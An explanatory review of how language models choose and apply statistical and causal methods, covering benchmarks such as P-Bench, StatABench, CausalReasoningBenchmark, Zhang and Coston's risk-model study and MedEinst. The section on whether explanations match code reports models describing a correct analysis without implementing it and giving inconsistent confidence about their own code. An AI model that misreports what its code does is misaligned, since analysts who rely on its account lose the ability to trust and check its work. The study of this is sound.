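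GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Miao and colleagues also don't say whether they ran it with thinking on, a setting that made a large difference on the atmospheric problems. The table is therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### Finding the outliers and fitting the line anyway

Miao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cancer genetics task, which is to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, the share of cells in the sample that are cancerous. A few tumours in the dataset have extreme values. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still fitted a linear regression and reported a highly significant association. Spearman's test, which uses only the order of the values, shows no significant association.

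Suppose nine tumours have 1, 2, 3, …, 9 mutations and purities of 50, 62, 55, 47, 60, 52, 58, 45 and 57%, respectively. There is no trend, and the correlation is −0.09. Adding a tenth tumour with 100 mutations and a purity of 90% raises the correlation to 0.89, and a linear regression then gives a p-value of about 0.0005. Nearly all of the apparent evidence for a trend comes from that one tumour, because its mutation count is so far from the others that it pulls the fitted line towards itself.

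Spearman's test replaces each value with its rank, so the tenth tumour's 100 mutations count only as the highest of ten, one place above the tumour with 9. The rank correlation is 0.2, with a p-value of about 0.58.

GPT-5.4's error looks like the cases in which DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled an atmospheric formula invalid and used it anyway. But the tumour task is a single case that Miao and colleagues chose as an illustration, and they don't report how often agents flag a problem and then ignore it.

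Replacing regression with Spearman's test also changes what the analysis measures. A regression estimates how much purity changes, on average, with each extra mutation, while Spearman's test checks only whether purity tends to rise or fall as mutations increase. If the extreme tumours are genuine, a biologist may care about how extreme they are, and ranking discards that information. The biologist would still need to know that the association depends on a handful of tumours, which GPT-5.4's p-value did not show.

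### What a failed task means

An agent can fail a task without misapplying a method, so GPT-5.4's 30.5% on hard tasks does not mean that it misapplied one in the other 69.5%. Miao and colleagues reviewed one attempt by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, at each of the 425 tasks. The model passed the Strict standard on 124. Another 185 (43.5%) were operational failures, where the agent never completed a usable analysis. It chose the wrong method in only 50 (11.8%), about one in six of its failures.

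GPT-5.4 writes much better code, so its failures probably have a different mix of causes. They may be more like those of Fisher-R1-7B, which is the same small model after further training on simulated statistical tasks. Its Strict score on the hard tasks, 30.6%, is almost identical to GPT-5.4's. Of Fisher-R1-7B's 213 failures on the whole benchmark, only 36 were operational. In 78 it set up the statistical model or design incorrectly, including 29 with the wrong method, and in 65 it mishandled the added data problems. Bad statistical choices therefore seem to cause most failures among agents that can finish an analysis, but picking the wrong test accounts for a fairly small share of those bad choices.

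Some answers scored as failures may not be mistakes. In a task on seriously ill hospital patients, the reference analysis keeps 5,732 of 9,105 records after filtering and dealing with missing values. An analyst who handled the missing values in another reasonable way would analyze different data and could get a different p-value. Miao and colleagues accept that several methods can be defensible for one task, so they left the choice of method out of the reward when they trained Fisher-R1. They still score each p-value against that of a single reference analysis.

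As published, the Strict formula also has no upper limit on z-scores, so an agent that reports a p-value of 10⁻¹² when the reference is 10⁻¹⁰ would fail, although no scientist would draw a different conclusion. Doubling the permitted difference raises GPT-5.4's score on the hard tasks from 30.5% to 38.4%, so the tight threshold explains some of the gap between its Strict and Raw scores, but less than half.

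P-Bench also has no matched pairs, so its scores can't show whether a model misapplied a method or was generally unable to do the task. The nearest comparison is between tasks with and without added data problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 12.1% of the altered tasks and 33.8% of the others. But the two groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

### Naming a test from a description

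Chatbots have done much better in medical studies that set an easier task. For *Evaluating the Accuracy and Explanatory Quality of Large Language Models*, Shukla, Pandey and colleagues (2025) gave 20 research scenarios to the free versions of six chatbots in August 2025 and asked which test to use. All six were right every time.

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Selecting Appropriate Statistical Tests* (Paolella and Tadinada, 2026) tested four free chatbots on questions drawn from 40 published health studies. Each chatbot's suggestions matched the published method in 30 to 34 cases, or 75 to 85%. The chatbots did worst on systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies, with 5 or 6 matches out of 10. Comparison with the published method doesn't establish whether a suggestion was right, since published studies contain statistical errors. Paolella and Tadinada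 ran each prompt only once, so the small differences between chatbots mean little.

These exercises are easier because whoever writes the description has already identified the relevant features of the data. Shukla and colleagues included details such as the type of variable and the structure of the groups to avoid ambiguity in their scenarios. A sentence like "we took ten readings from each of ten patients" makes the problem easy to spot, whereas an agent with a spreadsheet of 100 rows has to notice that the patient numbers repeat. All six chatbots correctly named Spearman's correlation when the scenario called for it. GPT-5.4, a newer model than the ChatGPT of August 2025, could almost certainly have named that test too, but it didn't use it on the tumours.

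A chatbot can also name the right test but explain it poorly. Five reviewers rated, from 1 to 5, how well the chatbots identified the necessary assumptions. The average was 5.0 for linear regression but only 3.0 for ordered logistic regression, a method for outcomes such as "mild, moderate or severe".

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares knowledge with practice more directly. The exam has 404 questions on 18 statistical topics, and 198 of them require the model to analyse a dataset by calling functions from a toolkit of 35. Every model did worse on these practical questions than on the others. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 68.6%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 66.3%.

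The reason for the drop is less clear. Zhu and colleagues examined 38 practical questions that DeepSeek-V3 failed and another model solved. DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong function or none in 19, misread the result in 9, and made technical errors, such as using the wrong answer format, in 10. They conclude that models differ mainly in statistical ability, but DeepSeek-V3's score on the practical questions rose from 54% to 85% when they ran it in CrewAI, a different software framework for agents. The model had the same statistical knowledge in both frameworks, so many of its original failures must have come from the setup.

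The exam is also deliberately harder than ordinary statistical work. To prevent models from relying on memorised answers, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the questions that two test models both got right. They kept a rewrite if at least one of the models then failed it, or if an expert approved it. This process can make a question worse as well as harder. For example, one rewritten true-or-false statement concerns the false positive rate in experiments where "the effect size is non-zero". A false positive can only occur when there is no effect, so the statement could reasonably confuse a careful reader.

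### Telling the model what to check

If models know the tests but don't check which ones fit the data, a prompt that tells them to check might help. Vilakati (2025), in *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models*, tried this with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two small artificial datasets. Microsoft Copilot graded the answers out of 4, and Vilakati reviewed the grades.

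On blood pressure data with unequal variances, GPT-4.1 scored 2.4 and Claude 2.6 with a plain prompt. Prompts that listed the checks raised both scores to between 3.8 and 4.0. On children's body mass index data, GPT-4.1's score rose from 1.2 to 4.0, while Claude got full marks even with the plain prompt.

The blood pressure comparison isn't quite fair, because the plain prompt told the models to perform a t-test and they then lost marks for not questioning it. The other prompts told the models to test for normality and equal variances, and one even named the two candidate tests. These hints pointed towards a replacement that any introductory textbook covers, which probably explains why they worked so much better than the bare warnings did on the atmospheric problems.

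A checklist can also omit an assumption that matters. None of Vilakati's prompts covers independence, so the doctor's 100 readings could pass every check and still produce the misleading z-score of 2.5.

Nor does passing through the checklist settle which test is right. The BMI data compare 15 children on a plant-based diet with 15 others. One child in the comparison group has a BMI of 52.3, while the rest of that group lie between 20 and 34. The published numbers are enough to run several tests:

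| Test | What it compares | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's t-test | Averages, assuming equal variances | 0.044 |
| Welch's t-test | Averages, allowing unequal variances | 0.0505 |
| Mann–Whitney test | Ranks | 0.016 |
| Welch's t-test without the extreme child | Averages, allowing unequal variances | 0.033 |

Vilakati counts the Mann–Whitney test as correct. Student's test is the least defensible choice because the variances differ by a factor of 13, but it leads to the same decision. Welch's test corrects for the unequal variances and leads to the opposite decision, with a p-value just on the other side of 0.05. The extreme value, 52.3, inflates the variance so much that it hides a difference between the averages, which is the opposite of the outliers' effect in the tumour data. A good analyst would first ask whether 52.3 is a typing error, a possibility not mentioned in any of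 the prompts.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a prompt leaves a requirement unstated. Models can infer such requirements, but less consistently when the model or the prompt changes, according to the summary in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026). An analyst who relies on a model to account for repeated patients without being told to may therefore find that the next version does not.

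The more explicit approach is to tell the model when each method is valid. Zhang and Coston trace this idea to *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024), which introduced the StatQA benchmark. Models had to choose suitable methods and the relevant columns of a dataset, and part of the study examined whether explaining each method's conditions helped. The overall conclusion was that models most needed to improve at judging whether a method applies. Current models are much stronger than those of 2024, so this conclusion is more useful for describing the problem than for estimating how large it is now.

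### Looking up the right function

An agent can also look up a test's conditions in documentation instead of relying on its user for them. *DARE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool covering 8,191 R functions. Each entry describes what the function does and what data it needs, including any distribution it assumes. The agent receives the three best matches before it starts work. On 100 statistical tasks, ten models averaged 31.8% accuracy without the tool and 62.2% with it.

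Much of this gain seems to come from more runs producing an answer. Without the tool, 162 of the 1,000 runs reached the 20-step limit without an answer, compared with only 26 with it. The tasks also suited the tool unusually well, because Sun and colleagues based them on example scripts from the same collection of functions that the tool searches.

Models often failed even when they had the right documentation. With the tool, 378 runs still gave a wrong answer. In one task, all ten models received the documentation for the correct function but failed because they set up a different statistical model from the one requested. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a similar problem with the handbook of atmospheric formulas.

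Miao and colleagues also tried the search tool on P-Bench, whose tasks come from elsewhere. On the hard tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's Strict score from 13.2% to 18.5% and the 14B version's from 23.7% to 29.1%. On the easy tasks, the larger model gained about 5 points and the smaller one lost 4, which is within its normal variation between runs. These are small, older models, and stronger ones might make better use of the documentation. Still, for an agent that has to work out what kind of method it needs, a gain of around 5 points is probably more realistic than 30.

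The search results also depend on how well the request describes the data. In one comparison, when Sun and colleagues removed details such as "high-dimensional" and "sparse" from the requests, the share of searches that ranked the right function first fell from 77% to 55%. The tool can use those features only after the user or the agent has discovered them, so it does little to help either one recognize them.

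### Choosing before seeing the results

Letting an agent explore the data more thoroughly also increases the risk of p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something is significant. Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, advises computational biologists not to delegate the choice of a statistical test to a language model, partly because models make p-hacking quick and easy. With the BMI data, an agent that ran all four analyses could report whichever p-value its user preferred and give a respectable justification for it.

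Auslander would let models suggest methods but wants the researcher to make the final choice before analysing the data. This is advice rather than an experimental finding. It conflicts with checking assumptions first, because someone who commits to linear regression before opening the tumour dataset can't know about the outliers.

Writing a rule in advance resolves most of the conflict. The researcher can decide to use Welch's test whatever the variances turn out to be, or state which extreme values would trigger a rank test. An agent can then follow the rule without seeing which choice gives the smaller p-value. The researcher can usually judge independence without seeing the data. The doctor knew before taking the first reading that each patient would provide ten, and could have planned to average each patient's readings.

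## Causal designs and risk models that do not match how the data arose

The doctor with ten patients could have found the problem in the spreadsheet, because the patient numbers repeat. A wrong assumption about cause and effect often leaves no such trace. To measure a policy's effect, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the policy, which no dataset records. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) states the general result that data do not determine a causal effect without assumptions about the process that produced them. Two processes can produce the same table and imply different effects. The analyst therefore needs to know how the data arose, for example who decided which patients got a drug and why, and that information may not appear in any column.

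Social scientists have standard *designs* for these problems. A design is a plan for a comparison, together with the assumptions under which the comparison gives the causal effect. Researchers call the choice of a valid design *identification* and the calculation that follows *estimation*.

### A false effect from unequal trends

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. Suppose that at the beginning of 2024 one city starts charging drivers to enter its centre and another does not. The table shows hospital admissions for asthma per 100,000 people.

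| City | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the charge | 60 | 56 | 52 |
| Without the charge | 50 | 49 | 48 |

From 2023 to 2024, admissions fell by 4 in the first city and by 1 in the other. The estimate is (52 − 56) − (48 − 49) = −3, so the charge seems to have prevented 3 admissions per 100,000 people. Subtracting the other city's change removes the effect of anything that affected both cities equally, such as a mild winter. Permanent differences between the cities also cancel out, because the method compares each city with its own past.

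The method assumes *parallel trends*, which means that without the charge, admissions would have changed by the same amount in both cities. The 2022 column suggests that they would not have, because from 2022 to 2023 admissions fell by 4 in the charging city and by 1 in the other. The same calculation for those years gives (56 − 60) − (49 − 50) = −3, even though the charge did not exist yet. If both trends continued, the charge had no effect.

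If the charging city had had 57 admissions in 2022 instead of 60, admissions would have been falling by 1 a year in both cities, and −3 would be a reasonable estimate. Someone with only the figures for 2023 and 2024 couldn't tell this case from the original one. Even with the earlier year, parallel trends in the past don't prove the assumption, because it concerns what would have happened in 2024 without the charge. The city might have opened an asthma clinic in the same month as the charge began. In the original case, subtracting the earlier difference of −3 between the cities' changes from the later one gives zero, but this is right only if the gap between the cities would have kept growing at the same rate without the charge.

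### An instrument with a second route to the outcome

People who vote in one election are more likely to vote in the next, perhaps because voting is a habit or because some people care more about politics. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) includes a study that separates these explanations with an *instrumental variable*, which affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. The treatment is voting in a local election in November 2007, the outcome is voting in a primary in January 2008, and the instrument is a letter that randomly chosen households received before the November election.

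Suppose the letter raised turnout from 30% to 34% in November and from 20% to 21% in January. Dividing the 1-point rise by the 4-point rise gives 0.25. For people who voted in November only because of the letter, doing so raised their chance of voting in January by 25 percentage points.

This calculation needs the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that the letter affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November. If the letter also made some people more interested in the January election, and that alone raised January turnout by half a point, the true effect of voting in November is 12.5 points. The half point becomes an error of 12.5 points because the method divides it by 0.04. Choosing the households at random makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't rule out this second effect of the letter, and the dataset doesn't record which way the letter affected each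 voter.

### Naming a design and specifying it

CausalReasoningBenchmark, released in February 2026, has 174 questions about 139 datasets. Of the questions, 120 come from political science papers and 54 from three textbooks. For each one, a model receives the data and a description of the study, and must name the design, fill in details such as the instrument and the control variables, and estimate the effect. The benchmark scores the design separately from the estimate, whereas P-Bench, which also has some instrumental-variable tasks, scores only the p-value and the decision.

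Sawarni and colleagues tested one model, GPT-5.3 with thinking on. It named the right design for 81% of the questions but got every detail right for only 38%.

| Design | Questions | Design named correctly | Every detail correct | Median error of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity (compares cases just above and just below a threshold) | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
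| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Comparison of cases with similar recorded characteristics | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

The model reasoned better than the gap between 81% and 38% suggests. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the effect at the threshold a "local average treatment effect", while the reference answer was "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the model's term. Accepting it would raise the overall score from 38% to as much as 54%.

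The 40% in the last row also comes mostly from one repeated mistake. In 24 questions about home visits to infants, GPT-5.3 answered that the data came from a randomised trial, although the visits are not described as randomly assigned. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused the mistake. On the remaining questions, the model named the right design 94% of the time.

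Other errors are harder to excuse. Among the 108 questions with a wrong detail, GPT-5.3 left out necessary control variables in 42 and chose the wrong treatment variable in 22. One study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles uses the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the right treatment and outcome but used no instrument, and instead compared men who had more sisters with men who had fewer. The sibling's sex was in the dataset, but recognising it as an instrument requires knowing how families form.

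Sawarni and colleagues chose studies with clear and defensible designs, so their benchmark tests whether a model can reconstruct a sound design. The model never has to reject a design, so the benchmark can't show whether it would notice that admissions in the charging city were already falling faster.

Choosing a design is much harder without the data. In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models only a policy's background and aim. On 74 studies published in 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 49% for its choice of method, and the best of the other models scored 54%. A program that always answered "difference-in-differences" would have matched 42 of the 74 studies, or 57%. However, a model's choice can differ from the published one and still be reasonable, because researchers can often study the same policy in several ways, and their choice depends on what data they can get.

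### From a design to a complete analysis

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether complete analyses arrive at the right number. In March and April 2026, seven models each wrote code for 100 artificial datasets. Of the 700 scripts, 426 ran, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed the check, 40 because the estimate was more than 50% away from the reference and 26 because the output contained no usable estimate. With a stricter tolerance of 10%, the failure rate rises to 27%. The models differed widely. Of the scripts that ran, Claude Opus 4.6 got 88 out of 94 right, while an older Kimi model got 10 out of 45.

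In August, Zhang and colleagues tested how much getting the right result depends on the design. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real studies, with the names of methods removed, and chose a design before seeing any data. Each model then wrote a script to apply its design to artificial data with the same structure as the study. The estimate and its standard error were both right in 15.0% of runs. When the models instead received the reference design, along with rules about units and standard errors, this share rose to 51.5%.

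Most of the remaining failures seem to have been scripts that did not run. Where a model's scripts ran under both designs, success rose from 36% to 98.5%. This resembles the atmospheric problems, where supplying the correct formula closed most of the gap. But the reference designs came from AI agents based on Claude, and the two Claude models tested did best with them. Without those two, success rose from 9% to 39%. On the two newest of six further studies, only the Claude models improved.

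Scores of this kind are uncertain because they depend on how the designs are marked. At first, only 23 of 187 designs (12%) had no serious mismatch with the reference. After a review removed disagreements that the study description could not settle, such as how to calculate standard errors, 140 (75%) passed. CausalReasoningBenchmark also compares each answer with a single reference, so its 38% may include some reasonable designs. CausalVerify doesn't test whether the exclusion restriction holds either, because its instrumental-variable problems test only whether the model can carry out the calculation.

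### Past decisions that changed the outcomes

A task that looks like pure prediction can also depend on a causal assumption. Suppose a child-protection agency wants to know which children are most at risk if it does not step in. Without family services, 40% of children with severe initial reports would be reported again within six months, compared with 20% of children with mild ones. Family services reduce both figures to 10%. In the past, hotline workers arranged these services for 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

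The agency's records will show repeat reports for 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13% of the severe cases and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19% of the mild cases. A risk model that fits these records perfectly would wrongly rank the mild cases above the severe ones. It would correctly predict repeat reports under the old decisions, but the agency needs to know what would happen without services.

One replacement is to train the risk model only on children who received no services, which recovers the 40% and the 20%. This requires *conditional ignorability*, the assumption that among children with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to help was unrelated to their risk without help. If workers sent services because of something alarming they heard on the phone but didn't record, the children left in the training data are at lower risk than others with the same recorded characteristics, and the model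 underestimates the risk. The method also requires some untreated children with each combination of recorded characteristics.

In August and September 2026, Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for past decisions when they write code for a risk model. The three settings were repeat reports about children, the healthcare costs of patients who might join a care programme, and the earnings of people who might enter job training. They gave eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the task and the variables, with ten sample rows. Each model answered each prompt 30 times per dataset at its default thinking settings.

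An answer counted as correct if its code used a valid way to predict what would happen without the intervention. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the code without running it, and agreed with a human on 104 of 105 answers from the newer models. The table shows the share of correct answers when models received no guidance, and when they received a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes and how the agency will use the predictions.

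| Models | Prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six older models (August) | No guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six older models (August) | Plain description | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models (September) | No guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models (September) | Plain description | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Newer models did not always do better. Without guidance on child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 24 times out of 30 and Claude Fable 5.1 seven times, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were never right.

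This is one of the few studies that test the same assumption in different fields. The same five models accounted for past decisions in 78% of employment answers and 2% of healthcare answers. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included discussions of the employment dataset, because it is famous in research on causal methods.

The cases differ in coverage as well as field. The intervention reached about half of the children and 10% of the jobseekers, but only 0.9% of the patients. Ten sample rows would usually contain no patient from the care programme, so the problem is harder to notice in the patient data. It may also matter less there, because so few records reflect the programme, but nobody ran the code to measure the error.

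### Why a description was enough

On the atmospheric problems, a warning that the usual formula fails recovered less than 9 points. On the problems in this section, a plain description was enough for every newer model, most likely because the replacement is easy, since one line of code can remove the treated cases.

Much of the models' success also came from the description, which told them that screening may protect children. An analyst who can write that sentence has already found the problem. Even with this hint, the six older models averaged 51% on child welfare, with a sharp split between them. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were right in 89 of 90 answers between them, while GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right in 2 of 90.

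Zhang and Coston tried seven prompts in all. Two others stated the target more explicitly in plain language, and one stated it in mathematical notation with the ignorability assumption. Another told the models to train only on untreated cases, which made at least 99% of answers correct in every setting. The most complete prompt combined the notation, assumption and instruction, and did equally well.

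Models usually wrote correct code without explaining when the method is valid. After the instruction to use untreated cases, the older models named an assumption behind it in 2.4% of correct answers and the newer ones in 21%. An agency could follow an answer that names no assumption without learning that unrecorded phone conversations might invalidate it.

The study includes no case where past decisions don't matter, so a model that always removed treated cases would get a perfect score. Removing them would be wrong for a hospital that wants to forecast its total costs with the care programme still running. The results therefore can't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

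### Whether the explanation matches the code

Without guidance, the newer models often explained the problem but left it in their code. This happened in 57% of child welfare answers, 40% of healthcare answers and 14% of employment answers. GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the effect of past decisions in 28 of its 30 child welfare answers but corrected for it in none.

This probably has a different cause from DeepSeek V4 Flash's use of a formula it had declared invalid, though the two look similar. GPT-6 Astra could write the replacement, because it produced correct code every time it received the plain description. The original request was to predict repeat reports, and a model that took this literally did what the user asked. In 63 of the 86 child welfare answers that acknowledged the problem without fixing it, the newer models also warned that their predictions did not show the risk without intervention.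 Such an answer is defensible, provided someone reads the warning before using the predictions.

The newer models also described their code accurately. The judge found a mismatch between explanation and code in only 1 of 450 answers written without guidance. The true number may be a little higher, because in a sample of 105 answers the judge missed all three mismatches that a human found.

The older models were less reliable, and extra information made some of them more misleading. Zhang and Coston counted a claim to predict the outcome without intervention as misleading if the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed the code. For the older models, the rate rose from 3.8% without guidance to 8.1% with the three plain-language prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the worst. With the basic description, its explanation matched its code in only 47 of 90 answers across the three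 settings, as it often described the right analysis without writing the code for it.

Asking the model afterwards whether its code avoided the problem is unreliable. Zhang and Coston asked the older models how confident they were that their child welfare code had done so. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model asked for a percentage answered that its code did not attempt this, but when given a list of options, it chose a confidence level. Someone therefore has to read the code, which is a concern because expert analysts usually follow the choices their AI agents recommend.

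### Using models to check other people's assumptions

A model that overlooks an assumption in its own analysis might still find the flaw in someone else's. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), the team behind CausalVerify, also tested this in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*. They wrote a short artificial difference-in-differences study of an environmental policy, with supporting evidence on 11 points, such as parallel trends and the absence of other policies that could explain the result.

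They then planted 33 flaws, one at a time. For 22 of them, they rewrote a passage to describe a faulty analysis, and for the other 11 they deleted the supporting evidence. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, searched the study for passages relevant to each point and rated the risk as low, medium or high. A rating of medium or high on the affected point counted as a detection.

In three runs, GPT-4o detected 73% to 76% of the flaws. It found 89% of the rewritten passages but only 45% of the deletions. When the search found nothing relevant, the system gave no rating, so missing evidence often went unreported.

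Splitting the task into separate questions may help. GPT-4o found 24 of the 33 flaws when it read the whole study once and rated all 11 points together, and 29 when it received the whole study again with a separate question for each point. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and the separate questions took 11 calls to the model instead of one.

The models differed much more in false alarms than in detection rates. The table shows how many of the 11 points each model flagged in the original study, which had no planted flaw.

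| Model | Flaws detected | Points flagged in the original study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 2 of 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 3 of 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 9 of 11 |

Claude Opus 4.8 detected more flaws than GPT-4o, but it also flagged 82% of the points when nothing was wrong, so its detection rate is almost uninformative. These figures come from one short, artificial study, and a strict reviewer might reasonably want more evidence.

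GPT-4o rated real papers much too severely. Zhang and colleagues compared its ratings with those of two human annotators on five economics papers. It rated 33 of 55 points, 25 of them more severely than the humans did and none less severely. Most of the excess severity occurred because searches found only loosely related passages, which the model treated as a sign that the evidence was missing. None of these papers evaluated a climate policy, so the system's performance on the studies it was built for is unknown.

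The system also checks only what a paper reports. It could flag a study of the driving charge for leaving out the 2022 admissions, but it could not find out about the new asthma clinic if the authors never mentioned it.

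## Medical diagnosis when a familiar pattern has one decisive exception

Doctors recognise many illnesses by matching a patient's findings to a familiar pattern. This method assumes that nothing else about the patient points more strongly to a different illness. When that assumption fails, the evidence is often in the patient's notes, so a model that reads them carefully can find the exception.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stick to a familiar diagnosis when one decisive detail contradicts it. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to keep using a habitual method, which Luchins showed with water-jar problems.

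### One changed line in a medical history

One matched pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden chest pain. In the inside version, which is the ordinary case, he has a collapsed lung. In the outside version, one line of his history is different, and the diagnosis becomes a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

| Finding | Version | Diagnosis it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young man who smokes | Both | Collapsed lung |
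| Sudden stabbing pain, worse on a deep breath | Both | Either |
| Breathlessness, fast heartbeat, low oxygen | Both | Either |
| A relative had a collapsed lung | Both | Collapsed lung |
| He has had a collapsed lung before | Ordinary | Collapsed lung, strongly |
| He has had a clot in a deep vein before | Altered | Pulmonary embolism, strongly |

A model without special tools diagnosed a collapsed lung both times. Chen and colleagues count the second diagnosis as an error, because clots in deep veins can travel to the lungs.

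This error is less clear-cut than using the linear formula for a doubling of carbon dioxide, because the model's answer, a collapsed lung, is less likely than an embolism but still possible. Suppose the findings common to both versions make a collapsed lung five times as likely as an embolism, and an earlier clot is 20 times as common among embolism patients as among collapsed-lung patients. The odds are then 20 to 5, or 4 to 1, in favour of an embolism. One in five such patients would still have a collapsed lung, and a doctor would order a scan before deciding.

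### How the pairs were made and checked

Chen and colleagues started with 226,814 records from DDXPlus, a public dataset of simulated patients with 49 diseases. They kept only cases where the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were within half a percentage point of each other. A language model then picked out the phrase that best supported the correct diagnosis and replaced it with a finding of similar weight from the rival's list of typical features, leaving the rest of the case unchanged.

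The filter doesn't fit well with the idea of a familiar pattern, because the ordinary case is already difficult if two diseases are nearly tied. This probably helps explain why GPT-5 solved only 54% of the ordinary cases.

An altered case stayed in the benchmark if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, which left 5,383 pairs. The same three models were then tested on the benchmark. Checking the cases was easier than the test itself, because the models were given the intended diagnosis, such as an embolism, and didn't have to name it unprompted.

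Some check of this kind is essential, because models are poor at writing such cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that six models made 900 attempts to edit a medical question so that its answer would change, and only 228 (25.3%) were valid. The most common fault, found in 385 attempts, was that the edit left the correct answer unchanged. If a benchmark included such a case, a model that kept the original diagnosis would be right but would be scored as having fallen for the trap. Chen and colleagues gave the model that wrote their cases much more help, including lists of each disease's features, so their failure rate should be far lower.

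Four physicians with more than eight years' experience reviewed 1,500 of the pairs against seven criteria, and 96.1% passed. Passing supposedly required meeting all seven, but only 94.3% passed on one criterion, and the overall rate can't be higher than that. Either one of the figures is wrong or the physicians applied a looser rule. The discrepancy is small next to trap rates of around 50%. The lack of a human score for comparison is a bigger problem. The physicians judged whether the stated diagnoses were appropriate but did not diagnose the patients themselves.

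### What the trap rate counts

*Baseline accuracy* is the share of ordinary cases that a model diagnoses correctly. The *bias trap rate* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the altered case the same diagnosis as the ordinary one, counting only pairs whose ordinary case it diagnosed correctly.

GPT-5 solved 2,923 of the 5,383 ordinary cases. In the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis about 1,516 times, a trap rate of 51.9%. It found the new diagnosis about 849 times and gave some other wrong answer in the remaining 558. The table shows this breakdown for some of the models, all of which reasoned step by step before answering. The last three columns are percentages of the pairs whose ordinary case the model solved.

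| Model | Ordinary cases solved | Kept the old diagnosis (trap rate) | Found the new diagnosis | Other wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
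| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

These are bad results. No model in the table got more than 29% of the altered cases right. A doctor who narrowed every case to the right two diseases and then tossed a coin would solve half of the ordinary cases and half of the altered ones, with a trap rate of 50%.

The coin-tosser also shows a weakness in the trap rate, which is 50% for someone who has no habit and just can't tell two diseases apart. Counting failures in the other direction, where a model solves the altered case but misses the ordinary one, helps separate habit from inability. Chen and colleagues don't give that count, but a later benchmark does.

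For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians write 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, each with an ordinary and an altered version. Given five passages from medical references, GPT-4o solved 155 of the ordinary cases but failed the altered version of 61 of them (39%). It also solved 130 of the altered cases but failed the ordinary version of 36 of them (28%). Most of the 39% is therefore what one would expect from a model that often gets cases wrong. The difference, about 12 points before rounding, may come from the model following the familiar pattern, or the altered cases may just be harder.

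The models' reasoning is better evidence of habit. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors on the MedEinst pairs, its reasoning left out the decisive finding entirely. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but gave it too little thought or explained it away. GPT-5 classified these errors itself, though human experts checked a sample and mostly agreed. A reminder to read the whole history might help with the first kind of error, but probably not with the others.

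### Are stronger models more prone to the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that a stronger model has learned the usual patterns so well that it overlooks evidence against them. They call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness" and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has one of the highest baseline accuracies and a trap rate of 60.9%. But they also write that robustness has no meaningful correlation with model size, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale makes the problem worse.

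Their own results only weakly support the claim. Across the 15 models tested without an agent framework, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate is about 0.5. It falls to about 0.26 without the two weakest models, which solved 15% and 7% of the ordinary cases. Among the three Qwen3 models, the smallest has the highest trap rate.

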